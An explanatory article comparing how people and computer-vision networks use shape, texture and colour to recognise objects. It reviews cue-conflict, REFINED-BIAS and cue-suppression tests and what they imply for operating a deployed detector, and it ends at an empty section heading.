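# How computer-vision systems and people interpret images differently, and what this means for running such systems

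## What people and vision models go by when they recognise an object

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, such as what a photograph shows, where in a scan a tumour lies, or how far away the car in front is. Since about 2012, most such systems have been neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. The best of them name objects in ordinary photographs as accurately as people do. But people and networks can rely on different features to reach the same name, and unusual pictures can reveal the difference. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin to produce an image of a cat's outline filled with wrinkled grey skin. People call the result a cat. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, gave 63.9% of its total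 score to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan", leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. Its top answer for the original cat photograph was "tabby cat", at 71.1%.

### From pixels to a label

A photograph reaches a network as a grid of numbers, typically 224 by 224 pixels with red, green and blue values for each. A classifier is a function that turns those 150,528 numbers into a score for each class on a fixed list. In a convolutional network (CNN) such as ResNet-50, the first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge. Each later layer applies filters to the previous layer's output, so deeper layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

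Singer, Cichy and Hebart (2023), in *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition*, give the layout of one much-studied CNN, VGG16. Five blocks of filter layers come first, and each block also shrinks its output by keeping only the strongest response in every small neighbourhood. Three more layers then combine everything that remains into 1,000 raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$, one per class. The last step, the softmax function, converts these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

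$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The percentages for the elephant-skinned cat look like probabilities, but they only show how the network ranks the classes on its list against one another. They always add up to 100%, even when the picture fits none of those classes.

The weights start random, and training adjusts them. Most of the networks discussed here were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, more than a hundred of them dog breeds. For each photograph, the training program computes a loss, usually $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the network's score for the labelled class. If a photograph of a tabby receives a score of 71.1% for "tabby cat", the loss is 0.34; at 10% it would be 2.30. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and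 continues with the next batch of photographs.

That formula uses only the score of the correct class. Two networks that give the correct labels equal scores therefore have the same loss, even if one relies on the outline of a cat's ears and the other on its fur, or on the sofa it is lying on. The label records the word an annotator chose but not the reason for choosing it. Researchers call a cue such as the sofa a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training photographs but isn't part of what the network is meant to recognise. In medical images, there are some shortcuts that people cannot see at all.

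Geirhos and colleagues report figures for BagNets, networks in which each feature is computed from only a small square of the image. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct class among its five highest scores for 70.0% of ImageNet test photographs. With 33 by 33 pixels it reached 86.4%, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small fragments therefore carry most of the information needed for the ImageNet task. These figures do not establish whether an unrestricted network relies on fragments, and a small square can contain part of an outline as well as texture such as fur.

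### Transformers and models trained with text

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Every layer updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of the lists of all the other patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. This operation, called self-attention, can connect an ear with the tip of a tail in the first layer, whereas a CNN needs many layers to combine distant parts. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested what these long connections do in DINOv2, a transformer that learned from images without labels and divides each image into a 16-by-16 grid. When they restricted attention in a single layer to neighbours one or two patches away, the model lost much of its ability to recognise objects from the arrangement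 of their parts, especially when the restricted layer was in the middle of the network. Blocking attention to these near neighbours instead had little effect.

Vision-language models learn from images together with text. Some, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learn to give a picture and its caption similar codes. Others join an image network to a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. A caption contains more information about a picture than a class name does, but here too the loss depends on whether the words fit, not on which visual evidence the model used.

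ResNet-50's answer to the elephant-skinned cat is therefore a poor guide to newer models. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that several recent transformers separate an object from its background using cues that people also use, such as whether a region is convex or surrounded. Randomising the textures did not hurt these models' performance. This shows that shape cues are enough for the separation, but not how much texture contributes when the same models name an object.

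### Cues, features, shape and texture

"Feature" can mean a property of an animal or a pattern inside a network, so Geirhos and colleagues call the property a cue and use "feature" only for the pattern. For example, a combination of filters that responds strongly to a cue such as fur, and perhaps also to dry grass, is a feature. Some features don't match any cue that a person could name.

Shape means all the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside its silhouette, such as the edge of a folded wing. Global shape is the overall outline and the arrangement of parts, while local shape is the contour of a small part, such as a hoof or a handle. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* by cutting photographs into squares and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid destroys the arrangement but leaves many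 parts recognisable, while a six-by-six grid breaks up the parts too.

Texture is a surface pattern whose statistics are much the same everywhere, so one stretch of a brick wall could replace another. Whether something counts as texture depends on scale, since a picture crammed with bottles is a texture even though a single bottle has a shape. Colour is hue, regardless of how it is arranged.

These categories partly overlap. For example, a wrinkle in elephant skin is both part of a texture and a short contour. Burgert and colleagues argue that pictures like the elephant-skinned cat contain local shape and colour as well as texture, and they dispute the claim that CNNs favour texture.

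### What people go by

Much of the evidence on people began with an experiment by the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones, described in Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*. They gave a wooden toy the made-up name "dax" and then showed children other toys. Some had the same shape but a different size, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape. When asked which of these was a dax, children went by shape, and so did adults in later experiments. This preference for shape when extending new names is weaker among Tsimane' speakers in the Bolivian Amazon than among English speakers in the United States.

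Psychologists still disagree about why children do this. In *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features*, Kenderla, Kim and Kibbe (2023) list open questions, including whether shape draws children's attention or serves as a clue to what an object is for, and whether the habit comes from learning nouns. Their experiments, with 151 children aged three to eight, complicate the idea of "same shape". The researchers named a cardboard figure, then offered the children one figure with the same outline and another that matched the original in whether it had a hole. Children treated both properties as relevant and showed no strong preference for the outline.

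Researchers use the term "shape bias" both for extending a name to a new toy and for recognising a familiar animal, but these are different tasks. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested recognition with pictures like the elephant-skinned cat. Fifty-two children and adolescents and three adults saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and pointed to one of 16 icons. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, between 88% and 97% matched the shape in every age group from four upwards. The true preference may be somewhat weaker, because the icons were themselves shapes, and Burgert and colleagues suspect that such icons steer undecided viewers towards shape.

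Studies of line drawings support the same conclusion without setting one cue against another. Drawings lack colour and most texture, yet adults recognise drawn scenes about as efficiently as photographed ones, according to the review *Characterizing internal models of the visual environment*. Singer and colleagues recorded adults' brain activity as they looked at 48 objects shown as photographs, detailed drawings and rough sketches. Information about the object's category appeared about equally fast and in overlapping brain regions for all three, though the signal was weaker for the more abstract pictures. The participants had studied the images beforehand, so the experiment does not show how people process a drawing they have not seen before.

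People can often recognise an object by its shape alone, but they also use colour and surface detail when these are available. *Examining the influence of picture format on children’s naming responses* cites experiments in which correct colour and photographic detail made adults name pictures faster and with fewer errors.

### What running a vision system involves

Suppose a road authority wants a roadside camera that lights a warning sign when a deer steps onto the road. Before buying one, the authority specifies which animals the system must detect, at what distance, in what light and weather, and how many misses are tolerable. Engineers test a model on images that represent those conditions. They also set a decision threshold, the score above which the sign lights up. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer deer but raises more false alarms. Once the camera is running, staff monitor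 its images and error rate for changes, and from time to time they install a new version of the model.

All of this work depends on judgements about images. Someone writing a requirement may list fog and darkness because they make deer hard for people to see, but not think to list a wet road or a new type of fence. Results from a test on a thousand photographs can predict performance on the next million only if the new photographs resemble the old ones in the features the model relies on. A threshold chosen for one road suits another only if the same score means the same risk on both. An engineer who checks this on a few difficult pictures will pick ones that look difficult to a person.

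Monitoring depends on someone noticing change. Staff will notice snow or a camera that the wind has turned, but they may miss a software update that compresses the images more strongly. Stronger compression can remove the fine surface detail that a model needs while leaving every deer as easy for people to see as before. The risk with a new model version is that it detects the same share of deer in the test set as the old one, so the authority treats the two as interchangeable, but the new version depends on a cue that disappears in winter.

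Where people and models use different cues to recognise objects, an operator has to measure which images are alike for the model, which are hard for it and which have changed in ways that affect it. If the cues were the same, an experienced operator could judge these things fairly well by eye at every stage.

### Different cues, different mistakes, worse performance

A network may recognise objects differently from a person, make different errors, or perform less well. These are separate claims, and each can be true while another is false, but people who read that a network mistook a cat for an elephant easily conclude all three.

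Using different cues does not necessarily lower accuracy. Doshi and colleagues built pairs of pictures in which both pictures use the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model solves a pair only if it names both objects, so it cannot succeed by using local detail alone. One vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels solved 23.61% of the pairs, and the vision-language model SigLIP solved 77.78%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their accuracy was similar, at 76.35% and 74.96% respectively, so a buyer who compared only those figures would think the models were nearly equivalent.

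Networks can be as accurate as people and still make different mistakes. Huber and colleagues found that networks trained on very large image collections sometimes outdid adults at naming objects in distorted pictures, but people and networks tended to fail on different pictures. On a scale where 0 is the overlap in errors expected by chance given the observers' accuracies and 1 is complete overlap, people of different ages averaged 0.361 with one another on noisy images, while people and the five networks averaged 0.127. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) reports a similar result for depth estimation, which is judging from one photograph how far away things are. Among 69 networks, the most accurate made errors that resembled one another's but followed a different pattern from people's.

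Young children recognise objects less accurately than adults but use similar cues. In the study by Huber and colleagues, children aged four to six recognised only 36% of undistorted clock pictures, against 97% for adults. However, they preferred shape, as adults do, and in noisy pictures they tended to fail where adults failed. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the children not yet having learned some of the categories.

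People and models can also rely on similar cues but give different answers. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave made-up names to familiar and invented objects and altered the pictures in up to 20 steps. They asked 30 adults and five vision-language models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the name still applied. For both people and models, added or missing parts mattered most, followed by deformed shape, which mattered more than texture. But by the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had dropped below 3 on a seven-point scale, while most models stayed between 4 and 6. Part of that gap may be due to models' tendency to agree, since one of them still gave a 6 in 30% of cases when shown two unrelated objects. The researchers also judged 18 of the 100 altered pictures they checked to be faulty.

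Suppose the road authority's camera model is right on 95% of images, and a human reviewer who checks every decision is also right on 95%. The reviewer catches none of the model's errors if both fail on the same images, but could catch all of them if they fail on entirely different ones. In that case, a model that makes different mistakes from people is the better one to pair with a reviewer.

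## Testing which cue wins when shape and texture disagree

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so Geirhos and colleagues first tried to separate shape from texture by removing one of them. They showed people and four CNNs 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, then the same objects as black silhouettes and as edge drawings. People and networks recognised almost all the photographs, but the networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes and worse still on the edge drawings. The networks may have needed texture, or they may have failed because silhouettes and drawings look very different from the photographs they were trained on. The cue-conflict test avoids this problem by keeping both cues in the picture and making them disagree.

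### How the test works

The test covers 16 everyday categories, including bear, bottle, car, cat, clock, elephant and keyboard. The 160 object photographs supply the shapes, ten per category, and another 48 photographs supply the textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture is a close-up of skin or fur, and for many manufactured objects it is a photograph of many objects of the same kind together. The researchers kept only source photographs that all four networks classified correctly.

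The researchers then merged the photographs in pairs using a technique called style transfer. A program adjusts a picture's pixels step by step to produce roughly the same CNN responses at each position as the object photograph, and the same overall statistics (which features tend to occur together) as the texture photograph. The researchers made 1,280 such pictures, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. They left 80 out of the analysis because the two categories were the same, as when a bicycle shape received a bicycle texture, so 1,200 remain.

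Ten people took the test. In each trial they looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds and then at the picture for 300 milliseconds (200 according to the paper's appendix). A noise pattern followed for 200 milliseconds to cut short further processing in the brain. This makes the comparison fairer, because a CNN passes information through its layers only once. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers kept the instructions neutral, telling participants to click on the category they saw and that no answer was right or wrong. The networks received the same pictures. The researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat", for example, counted as "cat".

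If $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that name the category of the shape, and $n_{\text{texture}}$ the number that name the category of the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

A score below 50% means that texture won more often than shape. People scored 95.9%, while all four networks scored below 50%: AlexNet, the oldest, scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

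In control experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people told to name the shape answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions. People told to ignore the shape and name the texture still gave mostly shape answers, about 70% according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024). A network trained on a different photograph collection, Open Images, favoured texture about as much as its ImageNet counterpart. The networks' preference for texture was weaker, though, when the researchers pasted textures inside plain silhouettes instead of using style transfer. Architecture alone doesn't explain the networks' low shape scores, since ResNet-50 gave 81% shape answers after training on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with the original textures replaced.

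### What the score leaves out

The formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. One names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2%. The other names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, even though the first matches neither cue in 90% of the pictures.

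For the same reason, a rising shape-bias score can mean that a model has become better at using shape or only that it has become worse at using texture. Engineers often compress a network by storing its weights with fewer bits, so it can run on a small device such as a roadside camera. When Kim and colleagues compressed ResNets from 32 bits per weight to as few as 2, the networks' shape bias rose while their accuracy on ImageNet fell. Measuring the two cues separately showed that the compressed networks had become worse at using both.

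The short list of categories also distorts the results. Suppose a network's top three classes for a picture are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". Rabbit isn't among the 16 categories, so the scoring skips it and records "cat", which may happen to match the shape. Scored this way, the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested named the shape in 20% of the pictures and the texture in 30%, on average. When all 1,000 classes counted, they named the shape in only 4% and the texture in 21%. The ratio between shape and texture answers can change much less than these percentages. ResNet-50's shape bias was 22% with the short list and 19% with the full one.

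Studies also report different scores for the same architecture. Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of 26% for AlexNet on the original pictures, whereas Geirhos and colleagues reported 42.9%. The two teams may have used copies of AlexNet with different trained weights. A published score for an architecture therefore does not reliably predict the shape bias of the copy a supplier has installed.

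### Whether the pictures separate the cues

The test assumes that each picture contains the shape of one category and only the texture of another. But style transfer defines shape and texture by a CNN's responses, not by what people see. Kim and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing networks' accuracy for each class on the shapes in the merged pictures with their accuracy on plain silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the merged pictures correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not with accuracy on silhouettes, so the pictures seem to preserve short contours better than whole outlines. Recognition of the textures was also related to recognition of shapes, which suggests that some shape remains in the texture. For example, a "clock texture" made from a photograph of many clocks still contains round dials.

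The method also doesn't ensure that the two cues are equally strong. In one picture, elephant skin makes a keyboard unrecognisable, and in another, clocks hide a bear. To find out how common such problems are, the researchers asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in samples of the pictures. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among raters that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

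These results make the human score of 95.9% harder to interpret. If people often can't tell what a texture is, they will name the shape even if they have no preference for it. The same difficulty could explain why people who tried to name the texture so often named the shape. The networks' preference for texture is harder to dismiss, because they named the texture more often than the shape, with or without the short list. But many of the pictures may have combined a strong texture with a weak shape, in which case the networks' score partly reflects how the researchers made the pictures.

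### REFINED-BIAS: measuring each cue separately

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which doesn't put the cues into conflict. Of its 20 categories, people recognise ten, such as hourglass and iPod, mainly by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, mainly by texture. There are 300 pictures for each. To make a shape picture, a program isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, it cuts patches from inside the object, where no outline is visible, and rearranges them. The 66 people surveyed identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

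The scoring uses the network's full ranking of its 1,000 classes. If $r_i$ is the position of the correct class for picture $i$, and there are $N$ pictures of one kind, the network's sensitivity to that cue is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A picture scores 1 if the model ranks the correct class first, 0.5 if it ranks it second and 0.01 if it ranks it hundredth. Plain accuracy would score the last two as zero. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities. The two sensitivities are also reported separately, which distinguishes a model that uses both cues poorly from one that uses both well.

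The following values from Kim and colleagues show how far the two tests can diverge.

| Network | Shape bias in the cue-conflict test | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, trained on blended and partly erased photographs | 19.8% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
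| CMT-B, which combines convolution with self-attention | 29.9% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| BagNet, limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels | 6.5% | 0.05 | 0.72 |

Adversarial training exposes a network to photographs with tiny pixel changes calculated to mislead it. The adversarially trained network in the table is less sensitive to shape than the standard one, but its cue-conflict score for shape is much higher because it rarely names the texture in the merged pictures. Training on blended photographs made ResNet-50 much better at recognising contours, but its shape bias fell slightly. The BagNet is a useful check on the method because it scores close to zero on shape, as a network that cannot combine information across more than nine pixels should.

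Standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of about 0.50 on REFINED-BIAS, which means no preference in either direction, compared with 0.78 on the cue-conflict pictures. Kim and colleagues also used REFINED-BIAS to revisit a disagreement about whether a preference for shape makes networks more accurate. On the cue-conflict test, the more accurate networks favoured texture among ResNet-50s with different training, but favoured shape among different architectures. On REFINED-BIAS, higher accuracy went with a stronger shape preference in both comparisons. Among the ResNet-50s, it also went with higher sensitivity to both cues.

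The new test also calls for caution. The researchers judged it partly by whether it gave the results they expected, for instance that training methods designed to promote shape would raise shape preference. The new test gave the expected results and the older one did so only in part, but this is weak evidence if the expectations are wrong. The results also depend on which categories are used. When the researchers chose categories without a distinctive shape or texture, the expected increases were no longer statistically significant. Contours on a black background are still unlike training photographs, and the top answer from CNNs was right for only 46% of the shape pictures and 63% of the texture pictures. Most importantly, REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network can use each cue alone, which doesn't show which cue the network would follow if both were present and pointed to different answers.

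### A test modelled on studies of children

A child who learns that a toy is a "dax" can be asked to pick another dax without being given a list of 16 familiar categories. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, adapted this kind of experiment for networks. Each trial has three pictures: a reference, one with the same shape but a different texture, and one with the same texture but a different shape. The researchers compared the numbers that a network produces for each picture just before its final classification layer to find which alternative was closer to the reference. Every trial counts as a choice of shape or texture, so none is excluded from the score.

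In Geirhos and colleagues' pictures, the texture covers the background as well as the object, which doesn't happen when someone looks at a toy on a table. So Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background to white in six steps. With the full background, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape in only 2% of trials. With a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture, and the vision transformers chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, using a method called DINO, reached nearly 100%. The pattern was very similar when the researchers went back to scoring the networks' class labels, so the background caused the change, not the new procedure.

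However, an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also showed a fairly strong preference for shape. In these trials the reference and the shape match had the same silhouette in the same place, so many of their pixels coincided. The researchers moved the objects to random positions to remove this overlap, and all the networks still chose shape more than half the time. They then tried unfamiliar shapes with unfamiliar textures, which is closest to what children see. The preference for shape was weaker, and some networks switched to texture when the objects were large. The untrained ResNet-50 performed at chance level when the positions varied, while the trained networks chose shape more often than their untrained versions. Training on photographs had apparently taught them something about shape that carried over to new objects.

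The two shapes in a match always came from the same source picture, so a network only had to detect a repeated outline. The experiment didn't test the harder task of recognising that two different cats are both cats.

### Shading and three-dimensional shape

Shading and the shadows that one part of an object casts on another show how its surface curves, but silhouettes filled with a texture lack both. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, measured how this omission affects the scores. They rendered 100 computer models of objects in ten categories, such as elephants, mugs and telephones, from 12 directions each, and covered every view with each of 100 textures from the same categories. They made two versions of each picture, both on a black background. One kept the original model's shading and shadows,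 and the other was a flat silhouette filled with the texture.

Across five networks, the average shape bias was 56% for the flat pictures and 70% for the shaded ones. The networks gave the shape answer for 46% of the shaded pictures, up from 35% of the flat ones, and the texture answer for 19%, down from 27%. The standard ResNet-50 scored 56% on the flat pictures, compared with 22% in the original cue-conflict test. Only Swin, a transformer that limits self-attention to small windows of the image, favoured texture on the flat pictures, and it favoured shape when shading was added.

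A group of 125 students named the shape correctly in 87% of flat pictures and 92% of shaded ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the networks' scores, because the students were told whether to name the shape or the texture, and a network that only outputs class scores can't receive that instruction. But only about 61% of the networks' answers for flat pictures matched either the shape or the texture, so the networks would have done worse than the students even if every texture answer had been a shape answer.

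People and networks also benefited from shading in different situations. When an object faced the viewer or appeared in profile, people were 95% accurate with or without shading. When it faced away, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained more from shading in the familiar front and profile views (12 percentage points) than when the object faced away (8 points). Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, whereas networks treat it as another pattern that resembles their training photographs.

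One of their experiments complicates this conclusion. They retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer, using shaded pictures of familiar views, and its results became more like people's, in that unusual views reduced its accuracy more for flat pictures than for shaded ones. In another run, which used all views, retraining the last layer raised the transformer's accuracy at naming shaded shapes from 62% to 97.7%. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have extracted enough information about shape, and the original last layer had given it too little weight. A network can therefore have a low shape bias and still contain detailed information about shape.

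### Vision-language models and the wording of the question

Models that answer questions in words can be told which cue to use. Gavrikov and colleagues gave the original cue-conflict pictures to a range of vision-language models from 2023 and early 2024, including LLaVA, InternVL, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. When the models had to choose one of the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, well above ResNet-50's and well below people's. When they wrote a short caption instead, their average shape bias rose only slightly, from 61.6% to 63.9%, although fewer answers mentioned the category of either the shape or the texture. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures describe only that generation.

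GPT-4V refused to answer about 10% of the multiple-choice questions. These refusals don't affect its measured shape bias, because the formula counts only answers that match the image's shape or texture. An operator would still want to know how often the model refuses.

The language model in these systems affects shape bias, which was between 9.5 points lower and 7.4 points higher in the complete systems than in their image networks alone. In the three systems whose internal scores the researchers could examine, the language model assigned almost all its confidence to one answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two highest-scoring answers included both the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. So the image network passes on information about both cues, and the language model largely discards one of them.

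To see whether wording could change which cue wins, the researchers asked the models to identify either the shape or the texture. Asking for shape made little difference compared with a neutral question, but asking for texture often shifted answers towards texture. They then had another language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the previous prompts' scores as feedback. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the resulting prompts moved the shape bias between 49% and 72% with little effect on the share of answers that matched either cue. A larger version of the language model was no easier to steer.

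A range of 23 points is large enough that a vision-language model's score means little without the prompt that produced it. But these results don't show that a sentence in the prompt can make a deployed system go by shape. Prompts shifted the models more strongly toward texture than toward shape, and even the best prompts left them far from the human score. The automatic search also chose its prompts using the same pictures used for the reported results, so the prompts may work less well on new pictures.

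### Using a shape-bias score

If a supplier tells the road authority that its deer detector has a shape bias of 70%, the authority would first need to know which test produced the number. The standard ResNet-50 chooses shape 2% of the time in a comparison of three pictures with textured backgrounds, 22% in the original test, and 69% on shaded computer models. On REFINED-BIAS, its shape preference is about 50%. Each figure describes how the network behaves with one kind of picture and one way of scoring, so none of them is the true value.

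The score is most useful for comparing two models on the same pictures, with the same list of classes and, for vision-language models, the same prompt. The supplier should also report how many answers matched the shape, how many the texture and how many neither. If the two models have similar shares of answers that match either cue, the one with the higher score follows shape more often when the cues conflict. A low score is a reason to check whether the detector misses deer whose coats look unusual, for example when wet or covered in snow.

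The 70% figure is not the share of ordinary decisions that depend on shape. In ordinary photographs the cues usually agree, and the detector may also use colour or the forest behind the animal, which the test doesn't measure. The figure also doesn't predict accuracy on the authority's own road, because strong adversarial training and heavy compression can both raise it while making a network worse at recognising shapes. The comparison with people's 95.9% is weaker than it looks, because that figure comes from ten adults who saw each picture for a fraction of a second and often could not have named its texture.

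The cue-conflict test uses images that the authority's detector will never encounter on the road, such as a deer with an elephant's skin. The detector is more likely to encounter fog that blurs a deer's coat or a bush that hides half its outline, and the cue-conflict score doesn't show how many animals it would miss in either case.

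## Testing how much a model loses when a cue is removed

The cue-conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues measures preference, which is the cue a model follows when two cues disagree. Reliance is the accuracy a model loses on ordinary pictures when a cue is missing. A deer detector might follow the skin when shown a deer with an elephant's skin, yet still find every deer whose coat is blurred by fog. Burgert and colleagues argue that preference and reliance can differ in both directions. A cue may win a conflict only because it is conspicuous, for instance because it also fills the background, and a model may rely heavily on a cue that usually loses such conflicts.

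To measure reliance, researchers weaken one cue in ordinary photographs and count the additional errors.

### The suppression test

Burgert and colleagues took 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories from ImageNet's validation set, 800 in all. Most were pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. The researchers altered each photograph in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they used the three-by-three shuffle described earlier, with squares about 75 pixels wide.
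- To disrupt local shape, they used the six-by-six shuffle, with squares about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour. This smooths fur but leaves strong edges in place.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw only one version of a given photograph, so nobody could recognise a shuffled cat from having seen the original. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and participants then chose one of 16 category names or a "not clear" button. The names replaced the icons that Burgert and colleagues suspected of biasing people towards shape. The networks received the same 800 photographs in all five versions. A network's answer counted as correct only if the ImageNet classes in the right category had a combined score above 0.5.

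The result is the retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. A ResNet-50 with basic training named 95.4% of the originals correctly but only about 26.3% of the pictures shuffled in a six-by-six grid:

$$\text{retained accuracy} = \frac{0.263}{0.954} \approx 0.276$$

The table gives retained accuracy for people and some of the networks. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer CNN, MobileNetV3 is a small one, and the last three rows list transformers.

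| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
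| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, while breaking up local shape reduced it by almost three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and that older CNNs depend mainly on local shape.

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the change in training alone raised retained accuracy under local-shape disruption from 28% to 62%. The newer method trains the model for longer and on more heavily altered photographs. Newer training methods do not always help, however. EfficientNet, another CNN, kept only 24%, even though its training also used 300 million additional photographs.

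The gap between people and networks also depends on the scoring rule. When the researchers counted the highest-scoring category as the answer, however low its score, ConvNeXtV2's figure for local shape rose from 64.7% to 74.8%, close to the human 76.3%. The basic ResNet-50 rose only to 36.1%. The order of the cues was the same under both rules, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on which rule is used.

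### Why a loss is hard to interpret

People follow shape in nearly all cue-conflict pictures, yet their performance fell less than any network's when the researchers disrupted shape. People could presumably fall back on fur, colour or a single recognisable part. A large loss shows that a model couldn't replace the missing cue, but after a small loss, the model may have ignored the cue or used it together with others that were sufficient on their own.

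*The Shape of Events* (2026) gives an example of a stronger preference for shape without greater reliance on it. One of its networks was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which raises shape bias. If that network had learned to depend on large outlines, shuffling the squares of an image should have reduced its accuracy more than an ordinary network's. The two lost about the same amount of accuracy, both when the squares were shuffled and when each was rotated in place.

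Shuffling also adds a false edge at every border between squares. To measure the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues copied the thin border lines from a shuffled picture onto the original, leaving the squares in place. With an eight-by-eight grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's retained accuracy to 54%, and real shuffling reduced it to 7%. With a four-by-four grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. False edges therefore account for a sizeable part of the basic network's loss. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the eight-by-eight lines, so some of its advantage over the older network may come from tolerating false edges rather than from using shape better. Modern training often includes photographs with pasted or erased rectangles, which look somewhat like shuffled squares.

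### Photographs, medical images and aerial images

Researchers don't need images that merge one object's shape with another's texture to suppress a cue, so they can use this test on images that have no obvious "cat shape" or "elephant texture". Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical and five aerial image datasets and compared them with networks trained on ordinary photographs.

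The photograph networks lost most from shuffling. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 88% depended more on local shape than on texture, so a few unusual classes don't explain the result. Exceptions that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which all have a distinctive repeating pattern.

Removing colour caused the largest losses on most of the medical collections. This is unsurprising because dyes and skin tones carry diagnostic information. It had no effect on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing the texture caused moderate losses for pictures of tissue and blood cells but little for retinas and skin. "Medical images" is therefore too broad a category for predicting which cues a model relies on. Some of these networks were also weak. The one for retinas was right on only 57.5% of the original pictures, so its losses are weak evidence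 about any product a hospital would consider buying.

Smoothing caused substantial losses in all five collections of aerial images. A field or a housing estate seen from above is largely a texture, so a network that uses texture here is using what defines the class. Aerial networks that started from ImageNet weights instead of random ones were up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour, and slightly more sensitive to the loss of shape. Two suppliers who train on the same aerial images can therefore deliver models with different weaknesses if they start from different weights.

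### Matching the damage

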